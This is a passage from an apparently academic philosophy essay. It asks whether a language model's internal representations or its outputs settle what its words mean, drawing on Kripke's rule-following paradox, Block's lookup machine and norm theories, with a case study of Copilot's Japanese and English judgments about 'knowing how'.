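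A hypothetical machine stores a list of every possible one-hour conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with it and sends the next line. It answers each later message the same way, using a conversation that starts with everything said so far. The machine meets the standard, but it only looks up lines that its programmers chose in advance.

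Block concludes that two systems could have exactly the same behaviour and dispositions, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. He calls this view psychologism. It doesn't imply that an intelligent system must work like a human being. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

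A machine of this kind could answer no about Tom in English and yes in Japanese, and do the same for the swimming student. Its answers would then match ordinary speakers' judgments better than Copilot's do. But it would have no concept of knowing how, and anyone who looked only at its responses couldn't tell it from a person who had mastered both languages.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that this is shown by its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares the machine to a man courting someone with romantic poetry that another man whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but the listener might hear the same poem from a man who had composed it himself. To tell the two men apart, she has to know where the words come from, and in the machine's case that means knowing how it works.

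Nobody could build the machine, because conversations of just 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real language models don't seem to be lookup tables, though they do memorise some text. Søgaard notes that they are generally too small to memorise all their training data. Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal when they tested it on the full range.

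Block's argument shows that matching outputs don't guarantee matching thoughts, but not that the meaning of a sentence depends on what produced it. The machine's "はい" would still convey in Japanese that Tom knows how to ski, even though the machine had no thoughts about him.

### The interpretationist reply

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett don't think having beliefs requires inner states of any particular kind. Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances, but has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the words together. To do this, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, an assumption Davidson called the principle of charity. On the interpretationist view, the speaker's beliefs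 and words have whatever content is assigned by the best interpretation of this whole pattern of sentences and circumstances.

On this view, a hidden state is at most evidence. It may help predict what a model would do in untested cases, but it can't override the interpretation that best fits everything the model does. An interpretationist could accept that Block's machine would have beliefs if it existed, or answer that, since it can't exist, sensible conversation is still good evidence of understanding in the actual world.

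In Japanese, Copilot answered yes about the ski student and no about the swimming student, about Ken and about the person in the Bike story. Three of these four answers are mistakes if it was using the English concept, but only one is if it was using the Japanese concept. An interpreter applying the principle of charity would therefore favour the Japanese concept, without any information about hidden states. But four stories are a small sample, and Copilot also got a control story about a puzzle wrong in Japanese, so it may not have been using either concept consistently.

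Small changes in a prompt can completely change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sort of instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Copilot's English and Japanese answers about Tom would then come from different agents, and their disagreement would no more be a self-contradiction than one between an American and a Japanese person. Another possible reply is that the model has stable beliefs but doesn't always express them, which raises questions about belief and sincerity.

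### What the shared state could mean

As in the earlier example, a model could have the same middle-layer state for Tom in English and Japanese but give opposite answers. If that state represents only his situation, it captures the facts to which "know how" and its Japanese counterpart apply, not the meaning of either expression.

Someone who thinks meaning lies in inner states can then look for the concepts in later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found Japanese-specific features in the last four layers of Llama 3.2 1B, including features for politeness markers and for legal and technical terms. These features don't concern skill, but they suggest that late layers do more in Japanese than choose the script. If a model applied a Japanese rule for "knowing how" in such layers, it would have two concepts of knowing how. Someone who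 looked only at the model's answers would reach the same conclusion.

Suppose the shared state contains the verdict that Tom doesn't know how to ski. The answer "はい" could then be a slip, like LLaMA2's answer that Toronto is the capital of Canada. If so, it would be reasonable to say that the model represented Tom as not knowing how to ski but failed to express this.

But a slip is a poor explanation if the model applies a Japanese rule consistently across many stories. If changing the shared verdict changed the English answer but left "はい" unchanged, the verdict would probably play no part in the Japanese answer. It would be like the information about ink in the map of Toronto, which someone could extract but the driver doesn't use.

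Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a model's words express a meaning when they arise from an internal representation of that meaning. By this standard, "はい" would express the result of the Japanese rule, and the shared verdict would not determine what "はい" means just because it came earlier or was common to both languages. The verdict might instead make "はい" less likely without preventing it. The model would then contain two conflicting assessments of Tom, and its internal states alone might not settle which one it meant.

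## The argument that meaning is normative, and whether it favours outputs

Mizumoto and colleagues think that meaning is normative and that internal states therefore don't determine it, so they would not look inside a model to find out what it meant by "はい". The debate they draw on began in 1982 with Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke's main example is addition, where the correct answers seem beyond dispute.

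### 68 + 57

Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit like this, and Kripke sets it low for convenience. A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5 if she wanted to use "plus" as she always had, because what she used to mean by it was quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

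All her earlier sums have the same answer under plus and quus, so they can't show which she meant.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and questions only what the woman meant by "plus". The sceptic doesn't question her memory and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, grants her perfect access to every relevant fact about her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word. Nobody would then mean anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke calls "insane and intolerable".

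She might answer that she was following a rule. To add 68 and 57, one counts out 68 marbles, then 57 more, and then counts the whole heap. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting for small heaps and gives 5 for larger ones. If she gave a further rule to explain "count", the sceptic could reinterpret that rule in the same way. A mental image of addition doesn't help either, because she would still need to know how to apply it to new numbers.

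Kripke presents all this as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" rather than as his own view (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). His solution to the paradox relies on agreement within a community of speakers.

### Three objections to dispositions

A more promising answer is that the woman was disposed to say 125 even before her friend asked about 68 + 57. This seems to be a fact about her past that fits plus and not quus. Kripke has three objections to this answer.

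One objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though no glass could survive the journey. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the glass there without changing it, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't give her the potential to become world champion with the brain she has.

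Kripke also objects that people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose a man always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a different function, for which 28 is the right answer.

The same problem arises with Copilot's Japanese answers, which were yes about the ski student and no about the swimming student. Copilot may have been using the Japanese concept and made a mistake about the swimmer. Or it may have been using a concept that covers people who have studied any activity except swimming, in which case neither answer was a mistake. This concept is as strange as quus, but it fits Copilot's dispositions perfectly.

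The last objection is that a disposition concerns what the woman will say, whereas meaning plus, Kripke thinks, concerns what she should say. He writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". Even if she were disposed to answer every possible sum correctly, he thinks this would be the wrong kind of fact to be her meaning.

### The argument about language models

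Mizumoto and colleagues apply this to language models in a few sentences. Written out in full, their argument seems to be:

1. The meaning of an expression settles which uses of it are correct.
2. A speaker's dispositions don't settle which uses are correct, so they don't settle meaning.
3. A model's internal representations bear on meaning only by giving the model dispositions.
4. So its internal representations don't settle what its words mean.
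5. So to find out what its words mean, we should look at its outputs.

Mizumoto and colleagues reject internal representations because "mere dispositions cannot constitute meaning". Their argument depends on the link between representations and dispositions, or something like it, though they don't state it. They support their claim about dispositions by pointing out that a person can judge her own dispositions to be wrong and try to correct them. They also have a practical reason for studying outputs, which is that internal representations don't reliably predict answers. That reason could be good even if the argument about meaning fails.

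### From "correct" to "ought"

Hardly anyone denies that meaning settles which uses of a word are correct. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green. Philosophers disagree about whether this implies anything about what speakers ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes a "simple argument" that it does. The argument infers from this correctness condition that speakers ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

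Taken literally, the conclusion obliges people to call every green thing green, which is impossible. Daniel Whiting avoids this by replacing "ought" with "may". Anandi Hattiangadi objects to the inference itself, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. They argue that "correct" here need only sort uses into two kinds, such as true and false. Someone who calls a red apple green has said something false, but it doesn't follow that she has broken a rule of language. She may be lying, or she may not care whether it is true.

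Whiting replies that the speaker still has the obligation, but that other considerations can outweigh it, as they can outweigh a promise. Hattiangadi finds this implausible, because a mere wish doesn't outweigh a real obligation. If neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether she tells the truth, Hattiangadi sees no obligation to use "green" correctly. Whiting insists that misusing the word is still a violation, though not a serious one.

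Mizumoto and colleagues cite Boghossian's *Is Meaning Normative?* to support the view that meaning is normative. Boghossian defended something like the simple argument in 1989, but the cited paper, from 2005, concludes that the thesis "has no plausibility whatever" for linguistic meaning. If the woman means addition, she should say 125 if she wants to tell the truth, but something else if she wants to mislead her friend. Boghossian points out that every fact is normative in this sense. If it is raining and you want to stay dry, you should take an umbrella, but that doesn't make rain normative.

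He makes an exception for belief. Whatever the woman wants, she ought to believe that 68 + 57 is 125, because beliefs are supposed to be true in a way that assertions are not. But he suspects that this "ought" comes from the attitude of belief rather than from the content believed. The same content can occur in a desire, or in a thought that one merely considers, and these seem to have no such rules. In *The Normativity of Content* (2003), Boghossian left the matter open, partly because understanding desire may require already understanding belief. To want snow, for example, one has to think that it isn't snowing, or at least be unsure.

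Boghossian later softened his view of language slightly. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he says that correctness is normative in that it involves a standard, even though it doesn't prescribe any action. A musical score, for example, makes some notes wrong without obliging anyone to play the piece.

Allan Gibbard, whom Mizumoto and colleagues also cite, argues that meaning involves a real "ought". He writes in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* that the meaning of "plus" is "somehow infused with how we ought to use" it. One of his examples is that one ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. He thinks this follows from the meaning of "nothing" alone, and holds even if a demon will blow up the world unless one believes both. Boghossian replies that the example is about belief. To apply it to language, Gibbard has to treat believing something as accepting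 a sentence of one's own language, but infants and animals have beliefs without having sentences.

Even if Gibbard is right, his view does little to help Mizumoto and colleagues, because he applies it only to the concept of meaning. He thinks the property of meaning something, such as meaning plus, is as natural as any other, so it could consist of dispositions or of internal states. Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, explains that Gibbard bases the normative on planning, which partly consists of giving oneself instructions. On that account, the reason to go on with plus rather than quus seems to lie in the right kind of plan.

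Andrea Guardo tries to derive an "ought" from communication instead. In *Is Meaning Normative?*, a reply to Boghossian's paper of the same title, he describes buying a ham sandwich at an airport by pointing and saying "May I have one of those, please?" The waitress understood him because she assumed that he was trying to use words as people ought to if they want to communicate. This "ought" also depends on an aim, but Guardo thinks that nobody can perform a speech act without aiming to communicate. A liar makes an assertion without aiming to tell the truth, but still has to choose the right words to convey the false message.

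For human speakers, Guardo's argument is better than the simple one, but we can't assume it covers chatbots. If Copilot doesn't aim to communicate, by his standard it performs no speech acts, and this "ought" doesn't apply to it.

Mizumoto and colleagues' argument needs only the uncontroversial claim that meaning determines which uses are correct. The problem of mistakes doesn't depend on an "ought" either. If a man's answer of 28 is incorrect, a theory that makes it correct is wrong, whether or not he had an obligation to say 38. But their claim that a model follows linguistic norms needs more than that uncontroversial claim. If Boghossian is right, a chatbot that says "いいえ" about Tom may say something false in Japanese, but the meaning of the words doesn't oblige it to say "はい".

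### Misusing a word

Some philosophers think there is another kind of correctness, closer to what Mizumoto and colleagues have in mind. A person can say something false without misusing any word, for example if she calls a red apple green because the light is bad. But someone who calls a Roman coin arcane because he thinks "arcane" means ancient has made a mistake about language. Similarly, Copilot could be wrong about Tom because it has misread the story, or because it misuses the Japanese phrase for knowing how.

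According to Alan Millar, anyone who uses a word with a certain meaning joins a practice and takes on a commitment to use the word accordingly. They can withdraw from the practice, so they aren't obliged to keep using the word that way. A critic can reply that someone who regularly says "arcane" for ancient things means "ancient" by it. Likewise, a model that consistently judged Tom by the English standard in Japanese might mean something different by the phrase. Anyone who calls this a misuse has to explain why the model's words have the meaning that Japanese speakers give them.

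### Can dispositions settle what is correct?

Defenders of dispositional theories of meaning usually answer the problem of mistakes by appealing to ideal conditions. The man who says that 19 + 19 is 28 might say 38 if he were rested, had pencil and paper, and checked his work. If what he means depends on what he would say under those conditions, 28 can be a mistake. Boghossian adds that the gap between a person's ideal answers and her actual ones may capture whatever normativity meaning has. If so, Kripke's third objection is much weaker.

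It is difficult to say which conditions are ideal. They can't be defined as the conditions under which he adds correctly, because that assumes he means addition, which his dispositions are supposed to explain. They have to be described without mentioning meaning, and Boghossian finds it hard to believe that suitable conditions exist.

It is unclear what the right conditions would be for a chatbot. Perhaps it should have plenty of time to reason and an instruction to be accurate. But for a Japanese question about Tom, someone also has to decide whether it should reason in Japanese or English, and this choice could determine the answer.

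Another reply is that a word means whatever fits its use best, even if the fit isn't perfect. The man's dispositions fit addition without carrying better than they fit addition, but addition is a simpler and more natural function, and he may also be disposed to defer to a calculator. Once we count these things, addition may be the best fit. Kripke rejects the appeal to simplicity. He argues that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what the woman meant only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about. A defender can answer that simplicity is part of what makes it a fact that she meant plus, and not just evidence for it.

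These replies also make it less significant that people can judge their own dispositions to be wrong. A man who checks his sum with marbles and changes his answer from 28 to 38 corrects one disposition because he has others, such as the disposition to trust counting over memory. What he means therefore isn't simply whatever he is disposed to say first, but all his dispositions together, including those to correct himself, may still settle it. This step of the argument is therefore disputed, though nobody has yet given an account of ideal conditions that most philosophers accept.

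### Inner states with standards of their own

A hidden state helps to explain a model's dispositions but isn't one of them, just as the arrangement of atoms in a glass explains why the glass is fragile. So one could accept that dispositions don't determine meaning and still ask whether hidden states do.

That depends on whether a hidden state can be correct or incorrect in its own right. Accounts that explain content by function imply that it can, because a state can fail to perform its function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, so a thing's function isn't the same as what it does or would do. If training gave a state the function of indicating whether someone can ski, the state is wrong if it indicates that Tom can when he can't, whatever the model then outputs.

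Information-based theories also give inner states standards of correctness. On the version Boghossian describes, to believe something is to have an inner sentence in the "belief box". The sentence means that it is snowing if, under ideal conditions, it would be in the box when and only when it is snowing. Under worse conditions it can be there when it is not snowing, and then the belief is false. Boghossian counts this as a dispositional theory, so Kripke's objections apply to it, but they apply because of the theory's details and not simply because the state is inside the system.

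Theories that base a state's content on what it was selected for are harder to dismiss as dispositional, because selection is a fact about the state's past. They still face something like the problem of finite dispositions. Training uses a finite amount of text, and a state that helped to predict it could have the function of indicating that people know how to ski, or of indicating this only about people like those in the text. An account of content by function therefore doesn't refute the sceptic, but it does allow an inner state to matter to meaning other than as a disposition. Mizumoto and colleagues would need an argument against such accounts, and the normativity of meaning doesn't provide one.

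### Outputs manifest dispositions too

Even if Mizumoto and colleagues are right that dispositions don't settle meaning and that internal representations matter only as dispositions, it doesn't follow that we should look at outputs. When Copilot answers "はい" to the ski question five times in a row, it manifests a disposition to say "はい". If dispositions can't settle what Copilot's words mean, it is hard to see how five manifestations of a disposition could settle it.

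Kripke first shows that the woman's past answers fit both plus and quus. He then considers dispositions, because they cover sums that she would have answered but never did. Someone who gives up on dispositions and goes back to outputs is therefore relying again on answers that fit both functions.

Each of Kripke's objections to dispositions also counts against outputs. Outputs are finite, and far fewer than the possible questions. They include mistakes, such as the five times Copilot answered no in Japanese about a puzzle it had misunderstood. And a record of what a chatbot said doesn't show what it should have said. If these objections rule out determining what a model means from its hidden states, they also rule out determining it from its answers.

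Mizumoto and colleagues might reply that they look for norms in the outputs rather than dispositions. But deciding whether "はい" conforms to a Japanese norm requires knowing the norm, which they learned from surveys of Japanese speakers. Copilot's answer may or may not match those speakers' judgements, but it can't establish the standard for its own correctness.

### The whole model and a part of it

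The phrase "despite its dispositions to do otherwise" has a related problem. Imagine again a model whose middle layers favour "No" about Tom in both languages, and which answers "はい" in Japanese. Let h⁽ˡ⁾ be its hidden state at one of those middle layers during the Japanese run, and h⁽ᴸ⁾ its last hidden state. The logit lens applies the output head to each:

softmax(W h⁽ˡ⁾) gives "No" the highest probability

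softmax(W h⁽ᴸ⁾) gives "はい" the highest probability

Only the second line describes what the whole model would do if someone asked it the question, and the whole model is disposed to give the local answer. The first line describes a shorter model, without the later layers, that is disposed to answer differently.

A car in reverse is disposed to go backward, because the gearbox is as much a part of the car as the engine. The engine turns the same way in reverse as in first gear, and if someone removed the reverse gear and connected the engine to the wheels through first, the car would move forward. But nobody would say that a car backing out of a garage does so despite a disposition to go forward.

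A whole model can also have dispositions in both directions, because it samples its words at random. At the higher temperature, GPT-4o was arguably disposed to say yes about the Bike story in Japanese about an eighth of the time and no the rest. But both answers come from the same final layer, so this isn't the conflict that Mizumoto and colleagues describe.

### What the claim can still mean

The original claim can be restated in several ways that avoid this problem. The most literal is that an earlier part of the model makes the final answer less likely. Suppose the model outputs "はい" with a probability of 0.7, and removing the verdict from the middle layers raises that probability to 0.9. The model would then give the Japanese answer despite the verdict, much as a person might speak a second language correctly despite habits from the first. "Despite" would be the wrong word if removing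 the verdict made no difference.

The claim could instead compare a chatbot with the model it came from. GPT-4o answered no about Tom in Japanese, and Copilot, which ran on it, answered yes. Perhaps Microsoft's changes replaced a disposition that the earlier model had. This would fit with Mizumoto and colleagues' explanation that they used commercial chatbots because these reflect their developers' policies and ideals. But if Microsoft changed the weights, Copilot no longer has the old disposition. If Microsoft only added hidden instructions, the same weights would produce yes with the instructions and no without them, so the underlying model would have a disposition to do otherwise, but under different conditions.

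On a third version of the argument, nothing in the model determines meaning. The standard for the Japanese phrase would come from elsewhere, most obviously from Japanese speakers, and we would judge the model's answers by it. That would be a good reason to look at outputs, because a rule for using a phrase applies to uses of it. Such a rule can make "はい" the wrong answer in Japanese, but it doesn't apply to a vector in the middle of a model, which isn't an answer in any language. Mizumoto and colleagues are right about this. However, on this version, outputs are important for judging whether a model speaks correctly but don't determine what its words mean.

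### What the sceptic would say about an inner vector

The sceptic's argument also applies to interpretability research. Suppose researchers find a direction d in the space of hidden states at one layer, such that, for a hidden state h, d · h is positive when the person in a story knows how to do something and negative when they don't. The sign is correct for all 160 stories the researchers try, and changing d · h changes the model's answers. They label the direction "knowing how". The sceptic asks why it doesn't stand for "quowing how", which agrees with knowing how in those 160 stories but differs from it in some story the researchers haven't written.

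They could write more stories, but they can only test a finite number. They could examine the weights and work out how the model would respond to stories they haven't tried, but this would tell them only about its dispositions. Complete access to the model wouldn't settle the question either, since the sceptic had already given the woman complete access to her own mind. They would still need a principle that determines which meaning goes with which numbers.

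Any such principle is open to the same doubt. Suppose the researchers adopt the rule that a direction stands for whatever best explains its activity during training. By that rule, d stands for knowing how. The sceptic can propose another rule that agrees with theirs except that d stands for quowing how. The numbers inside the model are the same under both rules, so they can't show which rule is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on normativity makes this point about principles that assign meanings to people's dispositions, and it applies equally to hidden states.

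The sceptic's argument doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so it applies to the brain of the ski instructor who wrote the stories as well as to the vector. It therefore doesn't show that the vector lacks content while the instructor has it. Anyone who thinks that people mean things has to reject some step of the argument, and whatever reply works for people might also work for some machines.

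Stories like Tom's and Ken's can still help show whether the direction tracks knowing how rather than ability or lessons. They can't rule out quowing how, but no number of conversations with a ski instructor could rule it out either.

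## Following a local linguistic norm and merely matching it

Even if Japanese speakers set the standard for answering "はい" about Tom, a model can meet that standard without following it. Someone matches a norm by doing what it requires, for whatever reason, but follows it only by doing so because the norm requires it. A guest in an old Japanese house who ducks under a beam just as his host greets him matches the norm of bowing without following it. Mizumoto and colleagues say that a model with a common representation may be following local norms, so their claim requires more than matching.

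### What following a rule requires

The usual starting point is Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he writes that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule". The guest may think he is bowing correctly and be wrong, so something other than his own impression must determine whether he is correct. Wittgenstein thinks a practice does this. He also thinks there could not have been only one occasion in all of history on which someone obeyed a rule. People learn a practice through training, in which a teacher gives examples, lets the pupil continue, and responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement.

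For Wittgenstein, a person can follow a rule with little going on in their mind. Someone continuing a pattern can give reasons for a while, but the reasons soon run out and they simply go on. "I obey the rule blindly", Wittgenstein writes. So a model doesn't fail to follow a rule merely because it never consults one. Wittgenstein also mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how, and he seems unwilling to deny that they calculate.

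The surroundings matter more to Wittgenstein. A dog trained to howl as if it were in pain still wouldn't be pretending, because the surroundings needed for pretence would be missing. Regularity matters too. Wittgenstein imagines a man who traces a line with one point of a pair of compasses and draws a second line with the other, constantly changing the opening. If nobody can see any regularity in what he does or learn it from him, the first line isn't a rule for him. Copilot's Japanese answers, yes about the ski student and no about the swimming student, are a little like this.

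Glüer and Wikforss think Wittgenstein eventually saw only an analogy between meaning and rules. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, defends the traditional reading, on which speaking a language involves following rules. He cites a 1939 lecture in which Wittgenstein imagines telling his audience that tailors now call a certain colour "Boo". His listeners could then fetch him a coat of that colour, and Wittgenstein says they would "automatically follow certain rules" in doing so. If Glüer and Wikforss are right about language, even Japanese speakers aren't following rules when they say Tom knows how to ski, so it would be unfair to expect a model to follow them.

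Wilfrid Sellars described pattern-governed behaviour, which lies between accidentally conforming to a rule and deliberately obeying it. In his 1974 definition, which Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour fits a pattern because training has reinforced whatever fits and extinguished whatever doesn't. The learner needn't intend to fit the pattern. A toddler who says "blue" only of blue things needn't grasp any rule, but her parents must, because they decide what to praise. Sellars thought that a mature speaker also has to grasp rules well enough to act on them.

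Kripke's answer to his sceptic relies on the community. He gives up looking for a fact that makes it true that the woman means plus, and instead asks when other people may say that she does. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may say so if they have observed in enough cases that her use agrees with theirs. Wright (1984) doubts that this solution works even if the sceptical argument succeeds. One difficulty is that the sceptic can also ask what makes it true that everyone in the community meant plus rather than quus.

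David Lewis analysed conventions in terms of expectations. Driving on the left is a convention in Japan because nearly everyone does it, everyone expects the others to do it, and each driver prefers to do it as long as the others do. Driving on the right would have worked equally well. On this account, a speaker who follows a convention must have expectations about other speakers and a preference that depends on what they do. Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms adds that people believe others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't (summarised in Liapis and Panagopoulos, *Technohybridism*, 2026).

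Robert Brandom holds that norms exist in the way people treat one another. Someone who says that Tom knows how to ski takes on a commitment. Listeners may ask for the speaker's reasons, draw conclusions from the claim, and object if the speaker later denies those conclusions. Brandom's account demands more of speakers than any of the others, because they have to acknowledge their own commitments and hold other people to theirs.

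### The parrot, the traveller, the botanist and the model

A parrot in an Osaka ski shop has learned to say "はい" whenever a customer's voice rises at the end of a sentence. When a customer tells Tom's story and asks whether he knows how to ski, the parrot gives the answer that most Japanese speakers would give. It would say the same about a complete beginner, so it would fail Kripke's test after a few more questions. Even if the staff trained it with rewards, they reinforced a response to rising voices rather than to skill, so it doesn't count as following the norm on Sellars's account either. It has no expectations about what Japanese speakers will say, and nobody can hold it to its answers. Like Wittgenstein's dog, it lacks the surroundings that would make its "はい" a judgement about Tom.

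Then a British traveller comes in who speaks no Japanese and, like Tom, has studied skiing but can't ski. His phrasebook lists the question the assistant is likely to ask, with instructions to answer "はい" if you have studied how skiing is done. He recognises the question and says "はい", though in English he would have said no. On Lewis's account, he seems to follow a Japanese convention, because he expects Japanese speakers to use the phrase this way and wants to do as they do. On Kripke's account, the assistant has no grounds for saying that the traveller means what she means, since he can use the phrase in only one situation. In Sellars's terms, he obeys a rule, but the rule is in English and only covers which sound to make. The result is mixed on Brandom's account, because the assistant can hold him to his answer but he doesn't know what else follows from it in Japanese. Wittgenstein says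 that understanding a sentence means understanding a language, and the traveller doesn't understand Japanese.

A botanist classifies a tomato as a fruit because it develops from a flower's ovary and contains the seeds. When a child at the market asks her what a tomato is, she first thinks "fruit" but answers "vegetable" because people at the market call it that. She follows the norm on all five accounts. The people she grew up among trained her in this usage, and she agrees with the stallholders about leeks and pears as well as tomatoes. She expects them to talk this way and is happy to do the same. If she asked for a kilo of mixed vegetables and found tomatoes in the bag, she would accept that she had no right to complain.

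She is still inclined to say "fruit". She would say it in her laboratory an hour later, and even at the market she can explain that botanists classify tomatoes differently. If shoppers started calling tomatoes fruit, she would too. So her answer depends on the norm, although she doesn't think the norm is right about botany.

The model that Mizumoto and colleagues imagine, with "No" in its middle layers and "はい" as its Japanese answer, resembles the traveller as much as the botanist, since all three have a concept that favours one answer but give the other. For Kripke, Japanese speakers may say that the model means what they mean if it also agrees with them about Ken, the swimming student and enough other people. For Sellars, its behaviour is pattern-governed if training reinforced the Japanese pattern. Lewis requires expectations and preferences, which a model may not have, and Brandom requires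 it to answer for what it says. For Wittgenstein, the question is whether the model's training and use make it part of the practice. The change of answer in the last layers doesn't show whether the model meets any of these conditions.

### Taking part in a practice or being a tool in one

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that training on human feedback brings language models into norm-governed practice. Pretraining alone doesn't distinguish what people write from what they ought to write. If people often misspell a word, pretraining rewards a model for predicting the misspelling. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe training as a statistical registration of norms rather than an acquisition of them. Feedback seems different, because a person judges a reply good or bad and training then makes similar replies more or less likely. This resembles the reinforcement Sellars describes and the way Wittgenstein's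 teacher encourages or rejects what the pupil does.

The comparison is weaker for a particular phrase. Raters mostly judge whole replies, for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and probably few of them have judged whether someone like Tom knows how to ski. They also follow the developer's guidelines, so they may be applying a company's idea of a good reply, whereas a Japanese parent who corrects a child's use of a phrase is passing on her own language.

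Critics answer that using models within normative practices doesn't make the models participants in them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that a model's apparent competence derives from human experience and normative practices, which it exploits through text that people have already made meaningful. In their framework, a person has to interpret the model's output before it amounts to a claim about the world. On this view, Copilot's "はい" about Tom is more like an example sentence in a dictionary than a remark.

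Another objection is that nobody can hold a model to account. If a ski school relies on a wrong answer from Copilot, the school can complain to Microsoft. It can also complain to Copilot, which will probably apologise, but Copilot loses nothing by apologising, and a new chat may start with no record of the apology.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a position between these. He distinguishes responding to norms, which means tracking them and repairing mistakes so that people can go on coordinating, from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments one can be asked to answer for. He thinks models already respond to norms and therefore take part in linguistic practice, but don't own the norms. To show that speakers needn't have elaborate intentions, he gives the example of a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. The example also counts against making accountability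 a condition of speaking, because nobody holds a two-year-old to her commitments. A critic could reply that adults expect the child to answer for her words one day and raise her accordingly, but don't expect this of a model such as Copilot.

Responsiveness is more relevant to Mizumoto and colleagues' claim. We don't have to decide whether a model is a responsible agent before asking whether it says "はい" because Japanese speakers use the phrase that way. But even if models generally adjust when people correct them, this answer may not depend on Japanese usage.

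### Whose norm is local

"Japanese usage" could mean the usage of living speakers or the usage recorded in a model's training text. If Japanese speakers began to require ability next year, a model trained this year might still answer "はい" about Tom until its developer retrained it. That answer would match the training text but not the norm of living speakers. The text may also differ from speech today, since many of its few Japanese examples about sports may be translations from English. Mizumoto and colleagues cite a count from May 2024 in which English accounted for 50.5% of websites and Japanese for 4.7%.

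The norm could also be the developer's. Suppose Microsoft had told Copilot to answer as ordinary speakers of each language do. Copilot's answer would then depend on the instruction and, through it, on how people speak. If Microsoft had instead told it to say "はい" about anyone who has studied a sport, the answer would depend only on the instruction, and Copilot would be in the same position as the traveller with his phrasebook.

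It is also uncertain whether living speakers have a norm about Tom at all. A survey can find a regularity, but a regularity isn't yet a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that one has become a norm: people correct those who deviate from it, they expect it of one another, and they write it into things like style guides and marking schemes. The ski survey tested none of these, and about a third of the Japanese participants said that Tom doesn't know how to ski. If we pick two Japanese speakers at random, the probability that they agree about him is

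0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.56

For a Japanese speaker and an English speaker, it is

0.68 × 0.19 + 0.32 × 0.81 ≈ 0.39

Two Japanese speakers chosen at random would agree about Tom only slightly more than half the time, and about Ken about 72% of the time. Wittgenstein thought that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions, and he noted that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. Japanese speakers agree far less than that about Tom. The Japanese norm may settle the clear cases, such as instructors and complete beginners, and leave Tom to the individual speaker. If so, answering "いいえ" about Tom wouldn't violate the norm, and a model that answered "はい" would be matching the majority rather than following a norm.

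### Tests that would separate the two

Unlike the parrot, the botanist would change her answer if people at the market changed theirs. Researchers can look for the same dependence on local usage in a model.

One test is to have native speakers correct the model. Suppose it answers "いいえ" ("no") about Tom, and a Japanese speaker explains that people who have studied a sport do know how to do it. If the model follows Japanese usage, it should now also answer yes about the swimming student, but still answer that neither student can do the activity. Its English answers should stay the same. If only its answer about Tom changes, it is probably just matching the correction. Researchers should also try a false correction that a fluent speaker would question, such as that Ken knows how to sing well because he sings well.

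Another test adapts the "Boo" example. Researchers tell the model that the staff at a ski resort call a guest "plim" if he has had instruction, whether or not he can ski. In other chats, they say that "plim" means a guest who can ski, whether or not he has had instruction. Tom has had instruction but can't ski, so the model should call him plim only in the first set of chats. The word is invented, so the model can't have learned this use from its training text. But a model that follows a definition in a prompt is doing what the traveller does with his phrasebook. A harder version would include later conversations in which the staff begin to use "plim" differently. In the lecture that Child quotes, Wittgenstein says that knowing the meaning of "boo" is using it as other people do. By that standard, the model should adopt the staff's new use and abandon the original definition.

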